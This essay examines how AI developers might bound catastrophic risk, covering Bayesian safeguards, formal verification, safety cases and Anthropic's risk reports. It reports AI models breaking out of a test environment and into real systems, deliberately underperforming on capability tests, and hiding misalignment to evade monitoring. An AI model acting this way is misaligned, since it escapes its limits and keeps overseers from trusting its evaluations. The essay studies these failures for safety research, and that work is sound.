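A developer that doesn't know which world model is right could use many of them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how to bound an action's risk in that case. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may badly understate a danger that only the right member foresees, but the true risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic prediction.

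A system that took every conceivable theory into account would never approve any action, since some theory predicts disaster from each one. Bengio and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to narrow the set. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the rule updates to a posterior probability according to how well the theory predicts the data. The system ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks any action for which the probability of harm is too high under any remaining theory.

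Here is an invented example with three theories and a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk from one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 25% | 1 in 20,000 |
| C | 5% | 1 in 100 |

If α is 0.01, the system keeps all three theories, bounds the risk at 1 in 100 and blocks the action. If α is 0.1, it drops theory C, bounds the risk at 1 in 20,000 and allows the action. The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is about 1 in 1,900, so a careless choice of α can produce an "upper bound" well below the system's best estimate.

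Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory had a prior of 1 in 1,000, 95 percent confidence would require α below 1 in 20,000. Keeping the chance of discarding the true theory to 1 in 10,000 would require α below 1 in 10 million. As a developer claims a smaller risk, less plausible theories can therefore block an action. The risk limit also applies to each action separately, so a system that takes a million actions a year would need a limit of 1 in 10 billion per action to keep the yearly total below 1 in 10,000.

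The theorem has demanding conditions. The true theory must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero. The system also needs data that are informative about harm, and it has to calculate the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues leave the data to future work. They expect to estimate the posteriors with neural networks, and acknowledge that an AI agent might learn to exploit the networks' mistakes.

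They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too large. An agent could pull up to 25 times per game and had 1,024 theories of how the levers paid. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every pull, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned very little. This happened even when the permitted risk was fairly high, because the pessimistic theories overstated the danger. With α close to 1, the safeguard blocked few pulls and the machine often exploded. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging the theories.

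Since all 1,024 descriptions started out equally likely, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 1 in 1,000. In practice the bound held much more often than the theorem required, but with a large α it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous pulls. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. A mentor who shows the agent which actions are harmless might help.

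### What the seL4 proof covers

Engineers have proved strong properties of some real software. A leading example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Military systems and some electric cars use it. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code, written in C, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). Later proofs showed that the machine code matches the C code, and that seL4 can stop one program from altering another's data without permission.

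The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no case of the kernel's verified code departing from its specification in more than 15 years of use. By the rule of three, fifteen years without such a defect would alone show only that the yearly chance of finding one is below about 1 in 5, so nearly all the confidence comes from the proof. Over the same period, developers found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

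The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code in the Arm version and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the processor works as described, that the kernel manages its caches (small, fast memories) properly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Heiser adds that the verification covers only one processor core, and that attackers can make some memory chips misbehave by accessing them intensively.

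These exceptions matter in practice. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a potential crash during cache maintenance on some Arm processors. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release fixed more problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic had reported several of them. An AI system trying to break out of a verified kernel would presumably look for flaws in the same parts.

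A developer that used seL4 to confine an AI system would therefore have to estimate the probability of escape from the chance that the proof's assumptions are false. If the chance of an exploitable hardware flaw were 1 in 1,000 a year, the proof couldn't support a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year. The proof would still be very useful, because reviewers could concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code.

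The specification can also be wrong. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Large systems are much harder to verify, since the effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size.

### Proofs about neural networks

People wrote every line of seL4 for a reason, and the proof could follow their reasoning. A trained neural network has much less reasoning for a proof to follow, but researchers can still prove some narrow properties. The usual one is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input will change the output. For an image classifier, a proof might show that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1 percent can't stop the network from labelling it "stop sign". The proof wouldn't show that the label was right, and it wouldn't cover other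 photographs.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an anonymous overview, says such proofs work for relatively small networks, up to about a million neurons in special cases. Language models pose other obstacles besides size. A proof that a model never helps anyone build a weapon would have to cover every possible conversation, and nobody has a precise definition of "helps".

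Researchers are trying to avoid the problem by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that analysed a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and proved the program correct for all numbers. He called this a toy example. The Singapore Consensus illustrates the limits of the approach with the analogy of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their mother.

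For networks that control machines, engineers can use a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the whole system safe if it passes certain checks. Nora Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). These work like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the height always falls, the ball must settle at the bottom, whatever path it takes. Finding such a function for a power grid may be very hard, but AI can search for one, and checking the result is much easier. The certificate still relies on a correct model of the grid.

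### People, biology and harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification will not soon give strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

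Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

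No one has a formal definition of harm either. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what else is happening in the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use a measurable proxy instead, but a capable system might satisfy it while still doing harm.

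Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. The owner of a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check which system is answering.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson had criticized a much harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list and reject any match, which requires no model of the human body. They also suggest AI chips that work only in permitted locations, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely. The properties to be proved concern software and hardware, much like those that seL4's developers proved.

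Where a proof has to involve people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a conservative model that allows for a wide range of behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do. The proof has to hold for all of that behaviour. This avoids false precision but, as with Bengio's safeguard, limits how useful the system can be. For example, a car that could never hit a pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian did, could hardly drive down a busy street.

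They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing. The AI would need an accurate model only for the plan it chose, which is not enough for a safety proof that has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI's model might also be in a form that no human could audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible to critics.

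The reply about narrow tasks seems right, but a bound on the failure of one barrier doesn't bound the risk of catastrophe. A synthesiser that blocks every listed pathogen doesn't stop a customer from making an unlisted one or buying a different machine. If proven barriers removed nine-tenths of a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10,000. The developer would still need tests, experts or risk models to establish both the original risk and the share removed.

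### The Safeguarded AI programme

To try to put these ideas into practice, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

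The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the work because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025). It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid advances in AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If a high-risk model is openly available, people can run it without a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper offers no protection.

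Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. Its main product, still under development in May 2026, is an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs together. In an earlier project, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

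Some of the new projects aim to contain AI agents, which would address failures like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment. But verified containment enforces only the limits that people set. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, the models had internet access, so they could attack outsiders without breaking out.

### When proofs become cheap

Proofs used to take enormous effort to write, and in 2026 AI greatly reduced that effort. The clearest examples come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a version that a computer could check, using Lean, a language and program for checking proofs. Anthropic reports that this took eleven days and that humans wrote no Lean except the one-line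 statement of the theorem.

In October the company Axiom Math formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, completed the Lean version in 24 days.

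| Proof | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, completed in 2009 | 200,000 | 11 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | 13 million | 11 days, by AI agents |
| Finite simple groups, 2026 | 43.1 million | 24 days, by AI agents under human direction |

The line counts are only roughly comparable, because the seL4 proof uses a different language. Still, developers could soon produce proofs about far larger systems than seL4. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project, AI models translated 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another and proved that the translations were correct. They completed 97 percent without help, and the company estimates that the whole job would have taken people almost three years.

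All three AI projects had an unusually clear goal. Mathematicians already agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed that the statement the agents proved matches the one in Lean's standard library. At Theorem Labs, a program could generate the specifications, because a correct translation is one that matches the original. There is no agreed statement of "this model will not contribute to a catastrophe" to check a proof against.

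Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, so that people can decide which one they meant. That would make mistakes easier to find, but it wouldn't show that none were left.

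A safety proof also depends on the assumption that the program checking it is correct. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a bug that made the proof checker Lean accept a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that a fix was already available. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, recommends some tests before anyone relies on AI-generated code. The seL4 Foundation considers errors in its own proof checker much less likely than errors in its assumptions about hardware, and they are surely also much less likely than errors in assumptions about people.

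Easy computer checking could still improve the mathematics in safety arguments. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and had to take another route. A computer could catch similar slips in a developer's risk calculation. It would not have caught the mistake behind the Castle Bravo test, where the bomb's designers left a reaction out of their model, because checking a calculation does not test whether the model behind it is complete.

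## Safety cases and the confidence they earn

Tests, forecasts, risk models and proofs each cover part of the risk, so a developer defending a bound would have to combine them. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the railway, offshore and aviation industries now use it too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks.

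### A small example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Several of the researchers worked at AISI. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits the risk into known and new kinds of attack. For known kinds, it looks at the easiest scenarios for doing harm, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one of the easiest scenarios, the model makes a technical person with no security training as good as an apprentice security specialist at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

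| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores below apprentice level on hacking puzzles | Test results, with an independent review | Testers may have picked puzzles that the model does badly |
| The puzzles are a good guide to real attacks | Trials with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Volunteers may not behave like attackers |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | The model may have underperformed on purpose, or attackers may have better training data |
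| The developer would stop a new kind of attack in time | Monitoring, and plans for revising the case and withdrawing the model | Harm may come too fast, or the developer may not want to withdraw a product |

The top claim depends on every row holding and on nothing being missing from the table. The second condition is hard to support because governments keep some attack methods secret.

Goemans and colleagues deliberately left out a numerical limit on risk. They wrote that linking test results to such a limit would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

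### Why inability arguments weaken

The template is an example of an inability argument, one of four kinds that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe:

- **Inability:** the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** it could, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
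- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges it to be safe.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" compares an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. Someone might believe the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail or is honest, or because the head of the security company says so.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start by arguing that their AI was unable to cause a catastrophe, then move down the list of arguments as AI improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, but only for fairly weak systems. An AI that could do half of the economy's cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, an ability the tests are meant to rule out.

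Some arguments that AI systems lack dangerous capabilities have already weakened. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed unable to escape to an unmonitored server. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, and METR could no longer use its hardest software tasks to put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do.

A developer can make an inability argument more robust by showing that its model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. The safety margin this creates has to cover any improvement after release, because users find better prompts and build software that helps the model plan and use tools. The margin shrinks with each more capable model. Once a model can do the dangerous task, the developer has to switch to another kind of argument, such as trustworthiness, for which it would have to show that the model will keep behaving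 well in situations that nobody tested.

Failed tests also become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest weighing evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one such measure is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose a harmless model fails a hacking test 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one fails 5 percent of the time. A failure then has a weight of 0.9, out of a possible 1, as evidence that a model is harmless. If dangerous models learn to hide their ability and fail 60 percent of the time, that weight drops to about 0.23.

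### Multiplying the claims

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that developers could give each one a probability and combine them. Suppose a top claim rests on ten others, all of which must hold, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each. If they are independent, its confidence in the top claim is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or about 60 percent. Now suppose the developer has two independent arguments, either of which would be enough to establish the top claim, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is

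0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent.

The results depend heavily on whether the errors are related.

| Structure | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, all needed, 95% confidence in each | 50% confidence | 60% confidence | 95% confidence |
| Two arguments, either one enough, 5% doubt in each | No doubt | 0.25% doubt | 5% doubt |

A shared cause of error makes an argument that depends on ten claims more reliable than multiplying their probabilities suggests, but it makes a second argument for the same conclusion less useful. Shared causes are common because the same company usually trains the model, chooses the tests and writes up the results. If the model recognises when it is being tested, every argument that relies on its test behaviour may fail at once. If two arguments each carry 5 percent doubt, even a 10 percent chance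 that they share all their errors would raise the combined doubt from 0.25 to about 0.73 percent.

Independence therefore needs its own evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of software that engineers check by testing, with 5 percent doubt, and by analysing the code, with 10 percent doubt. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent doubt. But if the engineers are only 90 percent confident that the methods are different enough, the paper puts overall confidence at 89.5 percent, below the 95 percent for testing alone. That seems too low, since the test results still have value even if the code analysis repeats their mistakes. If the engineers fall back on testing in that case, their overall confidence is about 99 percent, though the doubt is still nearly twice what multiplication gave.

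### Putting numbers on a real template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a numerical example for a small part of Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim that a developer could deal with a new kind of attack within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the model offline within another day. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent to the evidence for these steps, and also allowed for doubts about the assumptions linking the evidence to the claims.

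Multiplying the confidence levels for the seven components gave about 20 percent confidence that the developer would act in time. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95 percent by either method, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and the full safety case has many more components.

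They also noticed that multiplying probabilities penalises careful work. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the result, so a developer that spells out its assumptions looks less safe than one that leaves them out. Their other worry was that human judgements are hard to reproduce, so they had language models play a panel of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat but doesn't make the probabilities correct.

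Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both methods, but by 2025 they no longer recommended either for general use. They still recommended multiplication for cases like this one, where each step depends on the one before. Where claims cover separate hazards, they take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In their example, three claims held with 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence give an overall confidence between 55 and 99.7 percent, depending on how the claims relate to one another. Someone has to judge which relation applies, and that judgement can affect the result more than the probabilities do.

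Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that such methods could give absurd answers. In one example, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 percent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject a claim that weak before calculating anything. They add that verbal estimates can mislead too, since officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

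### From confidence to a bound

A safety case could be wrong without causing a disaster, so 95 percent confidence in the case does not imply a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. To get from confidence to risk, Bloomfield and Rushby in effect use Ord and colleagues' formula for argument failure. It multiplies the risk if the case is right by the probability that it is right, multiplies the risk if the case is wrong by the probability that it is wrong, and adds the two.

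Suppose a sound case would put the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the imagined developer wants to claim a total below 1 in 10,000. The risk if the case is wrong then has to stay below these limits:

| Confidence in the case | Highest allowable risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 95% | 1 in 550 |
| 99.75% | 1 in 28 |

High confidence in a safety case would help a great deal, but the developer would still need another source for the numbers in a risk bound. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants a numerical result to write the number into the claim itself, such as "the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year", and then find evidence for it. A safety case can therefore support a numerical bound only if the tests, experts or risk models it relies on can supply one.

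A safety case might reduce the amount of testing needed. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aviation engineers start with strong grounds to believe the software has no critical faults. If they are 95 percent confident of this, a period without failures can justify expecting about ten times as long without one. On the first day, they also need assurance only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, not for the aircraft type's whole lifetime, and they can use that experience to justify the next stage.

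An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few users and widen access gradually, but it would first need comparable grounds for confidence in the model. It would also have to start again with each new model. A misaligned model that was waiting for a better opportunity would still build up a clean record.

### Looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby would base the main decision on "indefeasibility", which means that the developer has searched for doubts and answered them thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

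The team records each doubt about a claim as it would record a hazard. Every claim that depends on the doubted one counts as unsupported until the team refutes the doubt, fixes the system or accepts the remaining risk as negligible. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Someone can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, to test how strong that argument is.

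Some engineers summarise progress by counting the doubts they have resolved, such as eight out of ten. Diemert and colleagues note that this count doesn't indicate how much confidence resolving each doubt should add. A team could also get a perfect score because it didn't look very hard for doubts.

Looking for doubts is probably more useful to an AI developer than multiplying made-up probabilities, because it leads to specific fixes. But some doubts about AI seem impossible to resolve. Barrett and colleagues describe circular reasoning in the template. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to monitor for them. But the monitoring might miss some, and assessing the risk from those again requires knowing what the attacks would be.

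Bloomfield and Rushby designed their standard mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls. They say justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. No developer understands a large AI model that well. On a strict reading, a developer could meet the standard only if the harm didn't depend on the parts of the model that the developer doesn't understand.

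### Experience in other industries

Decades of use don't prove that safety cases prevent accidents. Industries that adopted them also changed their designs, training and regulation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. The excellent safety record of airliners isn't clear evidence for safety cases either, because developers of their most critical software work to a standard with 71 set objectives.

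There is better evidence of how safety cases go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because their writers set out to show that the system is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson has also warned that reviewers may not notice what an argument leaves out.

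Outside critics can help. Barrett and colleagues report that external reviewers of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators commission a risk case from outside experts and judge it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The ministry's experience is worth examining, but its decision doesn't show that a well-funded opponent would fail to find mistakes in an AI developer's case.

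Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI researchers for borrowing the name of the safety case without most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly propose to write one after training, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. A case that only approves a finished product risks becoming what critics call "paper safety".

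This is a fair criticism of the template, which starts with a finished model. A developer that had removed dangerous biological material from the training data, for example, would have evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. Still, design decisions are weaker evidence about an AI model than about an aircraft, because developers choose the training process but can't fully predict what the model will learn from it.

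Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides seem to disagree less than their statements suggest, since both object to a company choosing its conclusion and then looking for support. Anthropic's risk reports are a practical test of whether a developer can avoid doing this.

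### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing, could supply some of the missing evidence. It might reveal that a model was underperforming on purpose, which would address one of the main doubts about inability arguments. It might also support a trustworthiness argument, and Clymer and colleagues describe one version in which developers show that a model internally represents whether its actions are safe and that it takes its own actions to be harmless. While attacking a real system, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. A reliable reading of its internal activity might have shown whether it believed that.

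Clymer and colleagues expected such arguments to need fundamental research advances, and developers can still explain only fragments of how their models work. But even a partly reliable tool can reduce doubt. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model is hiding something, and it has a tool that would clear 90 percent of honest models and 30 percent of deceptive ones. If the tool clears the model, the developer's estimate should fall to about 1.7 percent.

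Lowering the estimated probability that a model is deceptive from 5 percent to 1 in 10,000 would take a far better tool. Even if the tool cleared every honest model, it would have to clear no more than about 1 in 530 deceptive ones. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing it on nearly 1,600 models known to be deceptive, and it would have to catch every one. Researchers can deliberately train models to deceive, but they would also have to show that models that learn deception on their own look the same inside.

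## What developers have claimed about their own models

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 and several more over the following year, and METR reviewed all or part of most of them. These reports are the most direct evidence of how precisely a developer will state the size of the risk, and so far Anthropic has given its ratings in words rather than numbers.

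### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025. They reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the pilot as practice for duties the company's policy might later impose.

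Anthropic then committed to writing a similar report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In the first, on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it didn't want compliance with its policy to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Assessing the risk directly avoids that problem only if the risk is easier to judge than the capabilities, which seems doubtful.

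| Published | Main models | Rating of the risk from misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 2026, before the August report | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

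A verbal rating can stay the same even when the risk changes substantially, as the third row shows. Anthropic believed that the risk had risen with Mythos Preview, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but it still rated the risk "very low". If "very low" covered everything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could have risen a hundredfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, without changing the rating. Readers know about the increase only because Anthropic chose to mention it.

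In August, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents, in which models had broken into real systems. It added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change may reflect a real increase in risk, greater caution or both. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell how far apart the two ratings are.

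*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes risk as moving up in two of four categories, misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons, though neither went above "low". The weapons category moved up because Anthropic's filters had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic assessed these weapons in February 2026, it was therefore counting on a protection that was partly missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the gap was the most serious disclosure in the report.

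### How the August argument works

In the misalignment section of its August report, Anthropic used the same structure as a risk model, with words in place of most of the numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misbehaviour that the company has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be a hidden tendency that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, such as a lasting aim of its own. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations, which the tests may have missed. The risk from each kind is

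probability of the misalignment × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

and the total is the sum of the three. Five of the report's eight main claims fill in these terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Whether safeguards would stop a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
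| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient. This claim corresponds to the leak term in a risk model, which covers harm from causes not on the list. Anthropic claims that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment into a model is low. It considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use, where models help build and test their successors.

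The remaining claim matters most because much of the other evidence depends on it. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm without anyone noticing. If that is wrong, a misaligned model could look well aligned in Anthropic's tests, and pervasive misalignment would be more likely than the company thinks. The model could also evade the monitoring meant to catch it.

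Suppose Anthropic estimated a 5 percent chance of pervasive misalignment and expected safeguards to miss 40 percent of the resulting harm. The product is 2 percent. If both estimates relied on the mistaken claim that the model was bad at hiding misalignment, correcting it might raise them to 20 and 90 percent, and the product would be 18 percent, nine times higher.

The claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" also depends on combining weaker claims. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews of the models' behaviour. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on its work with training processes designed to be adversarial, and separately based on how it trained these models.

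Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if each adds new information. Suppose an observer puts the probability of hidden misalignment at 30 percent, then learns three reassuring facts, each half as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not. If the facts are independent, the probability falls to about 5 percent. If all three depend on the same ability to notice hidden misbehaviour, they may count as one fact, and the probability falls only to about 18 percent. Some of Anthropic's evidence overlaps in this way, because both earlier and current models have been through tests that a deceptive model might pass.

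Anthropic lists limitations related to the same weakness. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Putting numbers on the words

Anthropic states all eight claims in words rather than percentages. Other organisations have published scales that assign probabilities to such words, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10 percent, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 percent. A probability of 10 percent is "very unlikely" on both scales, though neither was made for AI.

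If pervasive misalignment has a 10 percent probability and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60 percent, there is a 4 percent chance of pervasive misalignment that the safeguards wouldn't contain. To claim a risk of less than 1 in 10,000 a year, the imagined developer then has to show that such a model would have less than a 1 in 400 chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. Anthropic's wording is compatible with a chance of 1 in 400 and also with a chance of 1 in 4.

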